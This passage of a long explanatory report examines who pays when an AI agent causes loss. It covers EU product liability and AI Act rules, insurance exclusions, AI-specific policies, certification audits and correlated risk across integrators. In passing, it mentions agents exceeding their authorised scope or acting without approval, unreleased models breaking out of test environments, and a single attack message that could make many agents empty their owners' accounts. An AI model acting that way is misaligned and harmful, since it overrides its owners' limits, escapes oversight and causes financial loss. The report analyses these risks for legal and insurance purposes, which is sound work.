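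A change is substantial under the directive if it meets the threshold set by product-safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. A general-purpose developer that foresees every possible use in its risk assessment therefore makes it harder to argue later that an integrator's change was substantial.

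These rules are hard to apply to agents that keep adapting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that product-safety law is unclear on whether an agent already in use counts as reaching the market again when its behaviour changes without anyone distributing a new version. For liability, the directive partly answers this by counting a substantial change from the moment it happens, including when it results from an AI system's continuous learning.

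### Evidence and presumptions

The tenant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the tenant has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who reads the test results. A defendant can also ask for the tenant's evidence.

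The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the tenant sues only the integrator, the tenant may be unable to obtain the developer's internal tests unless national law allows it another way. The tenant therefore has a reason to sue both firms from the start, even if the integrator could easily pay.

Countries differ on what evidence a defendant must produce. According to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Denmark's draft lets courts order a firm to create new documents by compiling evidence it already has. Finland's draft lets courts order only how a firm presents existing evidence, and it rules out fines for refusing. An integrator with two years of raw logs might have to turn them into a readable timeline in Denmark but might be able to hand over something much rougher in Finland.

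Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log counts if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that turns off the heating during a frost is fairly similar, but a model that returns the word "off" in 15% of cases is not, because its developer can argue that a language model's output normally varies.

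A further presumption applies to complex products and may matter most for AI. If proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, the tenant need only show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The tenant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

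The 200 test runs should be enough to show a likely defect in the agent. They are also reasonable initial evidence of a defect in the model, though the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the integrator's instructions were ambiguous.

### The defences

A maker of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was sold. This defence is of little use to a firm that keeps control of its software, because the firm remains liable for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety. Developers of hosted models and most integrators keep this kind of control.

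Both firms can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the firm itself knew. Since everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes ignore instructions, it should fail for the flood. It is more likely to succeed if the harm came from a new type of attack that no researcher had described. Finland won't allow the defence, according to Freeman and colleagues, while Germany's draft kept it.

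The developer has a better defence of its own. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from its maker. The defence resembles the American rule for suppliers of sound components. The developer should win if the integrator gave the model no instruction about frost. If the integrator did give one and the model failed to follow it, the developer will argue that a well-designed agent would have blocked the command anyway.

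The outcome depends on how broadly courts read "attributable to the design". A better-designed agent would have prevented almost every accident caused by an agent, so on a broad reading developers would nearly always escape liability. The narrower reading is more convincing because, under the directive, victims should be able to claim from both the component's maker and the product's maker when a defective component causes harm. A broad defence would remove most of that right.

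The integrator has no equivalent defence. Proof that the fault lay entirely in the model does not help it against the tenant.

### What contracts can still do

A contract cannot limit or exclude the tenant's rights under the directive. Neither the developer's liability cap nor an agreement that the integrator will bear all liability affects those rights.

Contracts between the firms still mostly apply. The directive lets a firm that has compensated the victim seek recovery from other liable firms, but leaves the terms to national law. If the integrator has paid the tenant's €60,000, the cap in the developer's terms may still limit how much the integrator can recover from the developer. If the tenant sues the developer instead, the developer can try to recover the whole €60,000 from the integrator under an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 terms.

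National law may soften this. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses. But the integrator may lose that protection if another country's law governs the contract.

Under a special rule in the directive, an integrator cannot recover from the maker of a defective software component if the integrator agreed to waive that right and the maker was a small enterprise. EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. The size test includes linked companies, so a start-up controlled by a large technology company doesn't qualify. The leading model developers are also too large to qualify, but the rule could protect a four-person firm that wrote the connection to the thermostats. A small integrator gains nothing from the rule when it buys components, but it might benefit if a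 boiler manufacturer built its agent into a heating system.

The directive is better read as letting national law decide whether large developers can limit recourse by contract, because it leaves recourse to national law everywhere else. An integrator could argue instead that the special permission for small firms means large developers cannot do so. Germany's government evidently thought national law decides. Freeman and colleagues report that its draft left out the special rule because ordinary contract law already allowed such waivers. The final German act may differ from the draft, so a small supplier should check it before relying on a waiver.

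### Becoming a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest regulatory duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a firm further down the supply chain counts as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a firm also counts as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

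An integrator that builds its own agent on a hosted model is that agent's provider even without Article 25. The article matters when a firm starts from someone else's finished system. If a developer sells a general office assistant and the integrator adapts it to rank applicants for caretaker jobs, the integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the property manager made the change without telling anyone, the property manager would be the provider instead.

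The developer can prepare for this in its terms. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, draft European Commission guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its terms and instructions. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to give the new provider information and technical help, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion can therefore keep the developer out of the high-risk category and leave the integrator to do the safety paperwork without the developer's help.

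A firm with provider status must manage risks and keep technical documents, and the regulator can inspect and fine it. That status does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation, but a provider's breach of a safety rule may help the victim's claim by leading a court to presume that the product was defective.

The two laws also treat the original supplier differently. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, it is no longer the provider of the changed system, but under the product directive, a developer whose defective component remains in that system can still be liable alongside the integrator. The applicant whom the caretaker agent unfairly rejects may have no claim under the directive, because discrimination alone does not trigger it, even though the integrator may have extensive duties under the AI Act.

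The start date of the high-risk duties also needs checking. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a recent package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act.

### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the shopkeeper more. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. It would have applied only to claims based on fault, but it would have covered businesses as well as people, and any kind of damage that national law recognised, including ruined stock.

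The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It formally did so on 6 October 2025. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

The directive leaves liability on other grounds, such as fault, to national law, so the shopkeeper's claim depends on the country. German law compensates businesses for careless damage to their property but generally not for purely financial loss. German courts also usually require the manufacturer of a defective product to prove that it wasn't at fault, which would help the shopkeeper against the integrator.

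France has been more generous. Its general rule on fault can cover purely financial loss, and its strict product rules have also extended to business property, which the EU's Court of Justice allowed in 2009. If France keeps that extension when it implements the new directive, a shopkeeper in Lyon could recover for the stock without proving that anyone was careless, while a shopkeeper across the border would have to prove fault.

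Another gap concerns harm that agents cause during a developer's own tests. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could use this defence for an unreleased model that breaks out of a test environment. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents of this kind have intensified the European debate about liability. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act, and one of the Greens, Kim van Sparrentak, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

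## Insuring the loss that remains

A small integrator that owes the shopkeeper $300,000 will probably recover little or nothing from the developer, but the right insurance can cover most of the sum. That insurance has become harder to identify because some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies while others have begun to sell policies written for it.

### What ordinary policies require before they pay

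General liability insurance pays when an accident injures someone outside the firm or damages their property. It also covers a short list of other wrongs, called personal and advertising injury, which include defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. The flood is the kind of loss this policy is meant for, because a pipe burst by accident and ruined someone else's stock. The ten payments to one plumber aren't covered because they damaged nothing. A client's deleted database isn't covered either, because electronic data isn't tangible property under the standard American wording.

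Professional liability insurance fits the ten payments better. Technology firms usually buy it as technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) insurance, which covers customers' claims that a mistake in the firm's product or service cost them money. These policies commonly exclude injury and property damage, which general liability insurance is assumed to cover.

Both kinds of policy pay only when someone else makes a claim. Cyber insurance also covers the firm's own losses, such as lost income, the cost of restoring systems and ransom payments. Most cyber policies are designed for a specific security event, such as an employee taking data without authorisation or an attack taking down a server, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal. But an agent can do as much damage with access that the firm gave it on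 purpose.

An integrator could hold three kinds of insurance and still collect nothing if its own agent deletes its booking records while tidying its servers, using a password the agent was meant to have. General liability insurance doesn't cover the loss, because the records belong to the integrator and aren't tangible property. Tech E&O doesn't cover it, because no customer has made a claim. Cyber insurance may not cover it either, because nobody broke in. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, so the integrator's best argument may be that the deletion was one, though the insurer could answer that the system correctly carried out the agent's command.

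Which policy covers a loss can depend as much on how the victim's lawyer words the claim as on what the agent did. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, calls this "classification risk". A complaint about a software defect may fall under tech E&O, while a complaint that the same software discriminated against job applicants falls under employment practices insurance. As Hinton reported in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss that would involve different policies, but they did not say which policy would pay for which loss.

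### What the new exclusions remove

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had introduced a much broader exclusion in 2025.

| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | What it removes | Does it remove cover for the flood? |
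|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Yes |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | No |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | Yes, if the integrator relies on that cover |
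| Berkley's | Directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims over almost any use or development of AI | No, but these policies seldom cover property damage anyway |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. An integrator probably couldn't escape the exclusion by arguing that the flood came from a command to a boiler rather than from content, because the definition depends on what the system can produce, and "off" is a response anyway.

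The integrator could also argue that the loss arose out of the frost, but American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so AI need not be the main cause. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may be enough, whether the insured business built the tool or bought it. So proving that the developer's model was at fault would not help the integrator here.

If the integrator's general liability policy includes CG 40 47, the integrator could have no cover for the flood. The general liability insurer would refuse to pay because an AI system was involved, and the tech E&O insurer would refuse because the loss was property damage. CG 40 48 would harm this integrator much less because it would leave the flood covered, but it could remove the property manager's cover for the photographer's claim over the advertisement.

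Berkley's exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not just to the policyholder's own systems. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it also applies to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content from third parties, its internal AI procedures and its breach of any legal duty about using AI. Lathrop GPM found that such "absolute" exclusions can extend to any product or service that incorporates AI. A firm whose only product is an agent would get almost no coverage from an E&O policy with such an exclusion.

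### How many insurers use them

Nobody outside the insurers seems to know how many of them have adopted ISO's AI exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but two researchers at the think tank RAND who read insurers' regulatory filings found no data on how many had adopted the exclusions, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know either.

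The filings do show that insurers want the option to exclude generative AI. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises an analysis by the data firm Insuraviews of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. Regulators had approved over 41% of these exclusions and rejected less than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably still pending. But filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it. Some insurers file early to keep the option open, then add the exclusion only for customers they consider risky.

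About 40% of those filings concerned umbrella and excess policies, which start paying when a firm's main policy runs out. An integrator with $1 million of general liability cover and a $5 million umbrella could therefore still have enough cover for the flood but not for a serious injury. If a victim won $3 million, the main policy would pay the first $1 million and the integrator would owe the other $2 million.

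Predictions that insurers will quickly adopt the ISO exclusions deserve some suspicion. George Lewin-Smith told Big I that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, an insurance start-up that sells policies to fill the gap the exclusions create. Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM partner, also expects rapid adoption, but she told Insurance Journal that some insurers may hold back because a policy without AI cover is hard to sell to businesses that use AI everywhere. A Clyde & Co partner quoted in Insurance News expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of uptake.

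RAND found that the largest group of insurers has neither excluded nor confirmed AI cover. A policy that doesn't mention AI is usually better for the policyholder than one that excludes it, because a claim that otherwise fits the policy may well succeed. Lathrop GPM offers an argument for holders of older policies: insurers would not be rushing to exclude AI losses if their existing wording already did so. But the integrator may have to sue its insurer to find out whether it is covered.

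### Why cyber insurers look more generous

Cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Reuters, which spoke to analysts and eight executives at major companies. Beazley said that its customers wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has added explicit cover for AI-related incidents to a policy that offers limits of up to $10 million to firms with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion.

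This is compatible with the rush to file exclusions, because the ISO forms apply to general liability and Berkley's exclusion applies to management and professional liability. A firm that renews all its policies in the same month could find that one now defines its AI cover more clearly while another no longer includes any.

Even when an insurer clarifies its policy, an integrator can also be left unsure which losses are covered. QBE told Reuters that losses stay within its cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That covers an agent that lets a hacker in, but it doesn't settle whether the policy covers an agent that uses a valid password and deletes the wrong records. Some executives described discussions of new exclusions, and some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed is not a cyber event.

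Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover it implicitly, and that explicit AI cover will start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about the next decade. But their argument about existing policies concerns liability, so it is little help to an integrator whose agent has destroyed the integrator's own records. It is also weaker for a firm whose insurer has just added the CG 40 47 exclusion.

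### Policies written for agents

Insurers have sold some AI cover since at least 2018, when Munich Re wrote its first AI policy, for a fraud-detection model. Cover that explicitly includes AI agents is newer, and four examples show how much it varies.

| Policy | What triggers it | Own losses | Others' claims | Limit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Model errors, harmful outputs, agent mistakes | Only regulatory costs | Yes | $25 million per insured, $5 million per model | Undisclosed |
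| Munich Re's aiSure | Unexpected errors in a model's performance | Yes | Yes | Flexible; up to 15 million euros or dollars through Mosaic | Undisclosed |
| ElevenLabs' policy, through AIUC | Reportedly false outputs and data leaks | Undisclosed | Apparently | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | An "AI Incident" | Yes | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Armilla, a Toronto firm that sells policies on behalf of insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, launched its product in 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) described it as covering claims caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. Armilla's current description, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, also lists incorrect decisions by agents and damage to other people's property. The flood would seem to fit this description, but the integrator's deleted booking records would not, because nobody else has a claim.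 An integrator that runs three agents on one developer's model should ask whether they count as one model or three, since its limit could be $5 million or $15 million depending on the answer.

The trigger needs just as much care. In one of Armilla's illustrations, a purchasing agent falls below an agreed order-accuracy score and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. The heating agent might have a similar target of following its instructions in 98% of cases. If it manages only 85%, the integrator can easily show that it underperformed. But if it manages 99% and the remaining 1% includes the night of the frost, a policy that covers only underperformance would pay nothing for the property manager's flood. An integrator should therefore check whether a single expensive mistake is enough to trigger a payout.

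Munich Re's *aiSure* describes insurance for small, frequent errors in daily use whose costs add up. A measured drop in performance can trigger a payout, so a firm may be able to collect for its own lost revenue without being sued. A vendor can also use the policy to back a guarantee. If the integrator promised the property manager that no more than one payment in a thousand would go astray, and then broke that promise, Munich Re could cover what the integrator owed.

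Munich Re also works through partners. Mosaic sells a version for AI developers and vendors, with initial cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic settles claims using measured performance data, which should be quicker than investigating fault.

Cowbell's policy suits the property manager better. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes an "AI Incident" as including an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval. That wording directly addresses misuse of valid access, which ordinary cyber policies handle badly. The policy may reimburse money that an agent sends without approval and the firm can't recover, so it might cover the ten payments to the bankrupt plumber. It may also cover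 usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, the cost of investigating an incident, and other people's claims over injury or property damage.

Cowbell will sell its AI liability cover through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). This means state regulators do not approve its wording and prices in the usual way, and state guarantee funds generally won't pay if the insurer fails. In 2026, RAND found no standalone AI policies in the ordinary, admitted market.

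Having two policies can lead to a dispute over which one pays. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer tried to prevent this in February 2026 with a package that combines cyber, tech E&O and AI liability cover. Chaucer pays for hacks, outages and failures in technology services, while Armilla's policy pays for losses from a model's behaviour where no cyber event occurred. Rules agreed in advance divide mixed losses by type of harm. The package has separate limits of at least $25 million for AI losses and $10 million for cyber losses, so claims for one don't reduce the cover for the other.

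Some AI insurance isn't meant for integrators. Testudo planned to insure businesses that use other companies' AI systems, such as customer service chatbots, but not firms that customise a foundation model into a product. Under that rule, the property manager could buy a policy, but the integrator probably couldn't.

### Can certification make premiums reflect safety?

An insurer normally sets prices from past claims, but few exist for agents. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says the company can instead examine a model to estimate how likely it is to fail. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) takes a similar approach. It wrote a standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits agents against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass.

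The audits try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or take dangerous actions. A firm that fixes the problems an audit finds should get better insurance terms, which gives it a financial reason to fix them. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared these better terms to the discount a driver gets for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

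If an integrator has a 1% chance each year of causing a $300,000 loss, its expected loss is $3,000 a year, and an insurer must charge at least that much to break even. If the audit leads the integrator to add a frost rule that halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $1,500. A certificate that costs more than $1,500 a year isn't worth buying for the discount alone. It may still be worth buying to win customers, and Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* reports that large companies are starting to demand proof of AI insurance from their suppliers.

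ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer service and sales, was the first company to get a policy this way. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) dates the policy to February 2026 and says existing insurers back it. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, modelled on real failures of AI systems. The company says this confirms that the agents are robust, but it doesn't disclose the number of failures, the insurer, the limit or the price.

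The 5,835 tests are less reassuring than they sound. Spread evenly, they come to about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed all 417, its true failure rate in such situations could plausibly be as high as one in 140, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Tests that try to provoke failure are also harder than ordinary phone calls, so the result can't be converted directly into a number of claims per year. The developer of the underlying model may also change it after the audit.

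To show that certification makes premiums reflect safety, AIUC or its insurers would have to publish claims data. The most useful data would compare many certified and uncertified agents that do similar work with similar access. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a claim each year. With 100 agents in each group, there would be about two claims versus one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, there would be about 100 versus 50, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

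Careful firms may also be the ones that seek certification, in which case the certificate would identify safe agents without making any agent safer. That would be enough for an insurer setting a price. Finding out whether the audits themselves reduce harm would require comparing the same firms' claims before and after certification, or checking whether agents with better test scores later cause fewer claims. Insurers would also have to show that better scores lead to lower premiums, and none of this evidence is public.

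AIUC's position is awkward because it writes the standard, sells the certification and arranges the insurance. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports the company's view that tying the cost of cover to audit results aligns everyone's incentives. That would be true if AIUC lost money whenever a certified agent caused harm, but existing insurers back the policy, and it isn't publicly known whether AIUC shares their losses. If it earns money from certificates and commissions, it gains from passing more agents, at least until the insurers withdraw over too many claims.

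TBPN Digest says that AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings, but bond issuers paid Moody's to rate their bonds, and many mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed in value in the 2008 financial crisis. Kvist's own example is car crash tests that carmakers don't run themselves. American car insurers fund a well-known crash-test body, and they want strict tests because they pay for the crashes. AIUC's insurers could create the same pressure by choosing the auditor or making AIUC bear part of every loss.

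AIUC also has a smaller conflict of interest. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic, but AIUC may have to audit agents that run on models from Anthropic or its competitors. Like AIUC, Armilla combines insurance with certification. Armilla (2026) says that each of its policies comes with a certification of the insured system, which it calls independent, though Armilla has a financial interest in selling the policy.

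### One fault, many claims

An insurer can cover a thousand shops against fire because they rarely burn down in the same week. A thousand agents that run on the same model can all fail at once. Munich Re notes that an AI system repeats a mistake until someone corrects it. If a developer's update makes a model slightly more likely to turn off boilers, every integrator using that model gets the problem on the same day.

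An insurer that covers 1,000 integrators, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $300,000 loss, expects to pay an average of ten claims a year, or $3 million. Correlation between the integrators' failures doesn't change that average, but it determines how much the insurer pays in a bad year.

| How failures happen | Average cost per year | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Each integrator fails independently | $3 million | More than $6 million, in fewer than one year in 500 |
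| Mostly independent, but a shared fault hits 200 integrators once in 200 years | $3 million | More than $60 million, in one year in 200 |
| One shared fault hits all 1,000 integrators once in 100 years | $3 million | $300 million, in one year in 100 |

In the middle case, each integrator has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of failing because of the shared fault. Shared failures account for only a tenth of the average cost, yet the insurer needs access to over $60 million instead of about $6 million. Whoever provides that money will want a return on it, so the premium rises even though the average loss hasn't changed.

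Selling more policies makes the problem worse. A larger number of customers makes an insurer's results more predictable when failures are independent, but when customers share a faulty model, ten times as many customers means ten times as many claims at once. The insurer would do better to spread its customers across models from different developers, but it may not know which model each customer uses, and customers can switch models in an afternoon. It can also buy insurance from a reinsurer, but the reinsurer may also cover ten other insurers whose customers use the same model.

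Besides a faulty update, RAND's list of events that could cause many claims at once includes an attack that works on many AI systems and a court ruling that makes a common practice unlawful for many companies. An attacker who found one message that made agents empty their owners' accounts could send it to all such agents. An outage at a major developer could stop thousands of agents without any of them making a mistake. AXA XL and S-RM included an outage at a critical AI provider among their four kinds of loss.

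Insurers can protect themselves by capping their total payout for one event or by excluding such events. A Verisk executive told Reuters that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for losses where one model or platform contributes to harm at many organisations. Such an exclusion would keep the insurer solvent but leave integrators without cover in the year they most needed it. They could then claim only against the developer, under the same standard terms, and would probably all do so in the same month.

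### The developers' own insurance

Developers buy insurance too, but apparently not enough for the largest claims against them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person said the figure was significantly lower, according to Dey's summary of the report for Reuters. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the copyright lawsuits against the company. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the insurance sector did not have enough capacity for model providers.

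OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, buy reinsurance and cover risks that other insurers exclude. It doesn't bring in much outside money by itself. If OpenAI put $500 million of its investors' funds into a captive and then lost a $500 million lawsuit, the investors would still pay. A victim might be slightly better off, because the money would be in a separate company rather than available for new data centres.

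Anthropic was using some of its own funds for potential settlements, according to the same report. A judge had just given preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, five times the highest figure for OpenAI's cover. No newer figure for either company's insurance is publicly known. Mosaic and Munich Re have offered developers cover since February 2026, but only up to $15 million per policy, or 1% of that settlement.

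These limits matter little for a single flood, because OpenAI could pay the shopkeeper from its own funds, but they would matter if a shared fault caused thousands of injuries. By then, other claims might also have used up part of the developer's insurance. RAND counted 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. If one policy covers both these claims and claims for harm caused by agents under a single annual limit, lawsuits by authors and photographers could use up that limit before an agent harms anyone.

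### When an insurer pursues the developer

If the integrator's general liability policy has no AI exclusion, its insurer pays the shopkeeper. With a $10,000 deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears), the integrator pays $10,000 and the insurer pays the other $290,000. The insurer can then usually claim against the developer in the integrator's place, a right called subrogation.

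The integrator's contract limits this claim just as it would limit the integrator's own, so with a $20,000 cap the insurer can recover at most $20,000 of its $290,000, before legal fees. Unless the policy says otherwise, many American states would let the integrator recover its own $10,000 first, leaving the insurer at most $10,000. A sensible insurer would drop the claim because it could recover so little.

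An insurer has an advantage over a small integrator because it may hold many claims of the same kind. If a faulty update caused 200 floods, the insurer could pay one expert to study the model and use the evidence in every case. But each integrator signed a separate contract with its own cap. If the caps were $20,000 each, the insurer could recover at most $4 million of the $58 million it had paid, and it would probably need 200 separate arbitrations to get it.

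Integrators can also damage their insurers' rights by accident. Standard general liability policies forbid the policyholder from doing anything after a loss that would weaken the insurer's claim against others. Signing the developer's terms before the flood is normally fine. But if the integrator later accepts $2,000 of free credit from the developer in return for dropping all claims, the insurer could have a reason to refuse some or all of the payment.

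The shopkeeper's own insurer is in a much stronger position. If it pays for the ruined stock, it takes over the shopkeeper's rights, and the shopkeeper never agreed to a cap. It can sue the developer in the United States for negligence or a defective product, and it can afford experts that the shopkeeper couldn't. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the developer, the insurer could collect $90,000 from it, more than four times the most that the integrator's insurer could recover under the cap.

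Under an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the developer could then pass the $90,000 and its legal costs back to the integrator. The integrator's general liability policy might cover that, because the standard wording covers some promises to take on another firm's liability for property damage. Tech E&O policies often exclude liability that a firm has accepted only by contract, and Armilla advises AI vendors to ask their brokers about this exclusion. If the general liability policy includes CG 40 47, the integrator would probably have to pay the developer's share itself.

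## One incident worked through, under standard and negotiated terms

The flooded shop example involved one victim and one bill. A payment error that affects many clients at once shows more clearly how contracts, caps and insurance divide a loss. The firms and figures in this example are invented.

An integrator sells an agent that pays its clients' bills. Over the past year, the integrator has paid the developer $400,000 for access to the model. Over one weekend, the agent sends $60,000 from each of 30 clients to the wrong accounts, $1.8 million in all. The recipients empty those accounts before the banks can act. Other clients then cancel, which costs the integrator $2 million in profit and brings the total loss to $3.8 million.

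Each of the 30 clients pays the integrator $30,000 a year. Each contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees, so the integrator can owe the clients at most $900,000 in total. Its insurance policy for the agent has a $1 million limit and a $50,000 deductible, and excludes the integrator's own lost profit.

### Standard terms, with no proved breach

1. The clients claim $1.8 million from the integrator, which had promised that the agent would pay only approved suppliers. The caps limit them to $900,000, so they bear the other $900,000 themselves.
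2. The integrator claims on its policy. The $900,000 is within the limit, so the insurer pays all of it except the deductible, or $850,000.
3. The integrator asks the developer to contribute. It can't prove that the developer broke any term of the contract, so the developer pays nothing.
4. The integrator bears the $50,000 deductible and the $2 million in lost profit, or $2.05 million.

The shares add up to the whole loss: $0 + $900,000 + $850,000 + $2.05 million = $3.8 million.

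The clients recover half their money only because the integrator broke a promise it had made to them. Many suppliers try to avoid making such promises. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026), a study of contracts for subscription software, found vendors adding clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* reports that the software company Docker goes further, disclaiming liability for anything an AI agent does and requiring the customer to defend Docker against claims over it. Under terms like these, the 30 clients could bear the full $1.8 million, because the integrator would owe nothing and the insurer would therefore pay nothing.

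The result also depends on how the loss is spread among clients. If the agent had taken all $1.8 million from one client, that client's cap would have been $30,000. The client would have lost $1.77 million, and the insurer would again have paid nothing, because $30,000 is less than the deductible.

The clients also rely on the integrator's insurance, although they may never have seen the policy. If the insurer refuses to pay, the integrator has to pay $900,000 itself in the year it lost $2 million in profit, and it may go bankrupt before it does. Only 13% of the contracts in Common Paper's latest figures require the supplier to carry any insurance. The law firm Honigman warns in *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* that a certificate of insurance isn't enough, because the policy behind it may exclude AI claims.

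### The most the developer could owe

Suppose the integrator finds a sentence in the developer's documentation that the model's behaviour plainly contradicted. An arbitrator accepts that this breach caused the wrong payments, and that the $900,000 owed to clients is a direct loss. The developer then owes at most $400,000, the fees for the past twelve months. If the integrator recovers its deductible first, it gets only $50,000, before legal costs, and the insurer gets $350,000, so the insurer has much more reason to pay for the dispute.

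If the integrator proved gross negligence under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the developer could owe $2.9 million, which is the $900,000 plus the $2 million in lost profit. Anthropic's terms have no exception for gross negligence, but California law governs them for American customers and limits the effect of liability caps.

In the leading case, New England Country Foods sued its manufacturer, VanLaw, for $6 million, accusing it of secretly offering to copy New England's barbecue sauce for the grocery chain Trader Joe's. Their contract ruled out claims for lost profits. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.*, Liu (2025) held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another person or their property. But Liu added that firms can limit what they owe for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. The court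 had already ruled in 2007 that agreements releasing a firm from liability for gross negligence are generally unenforceable.

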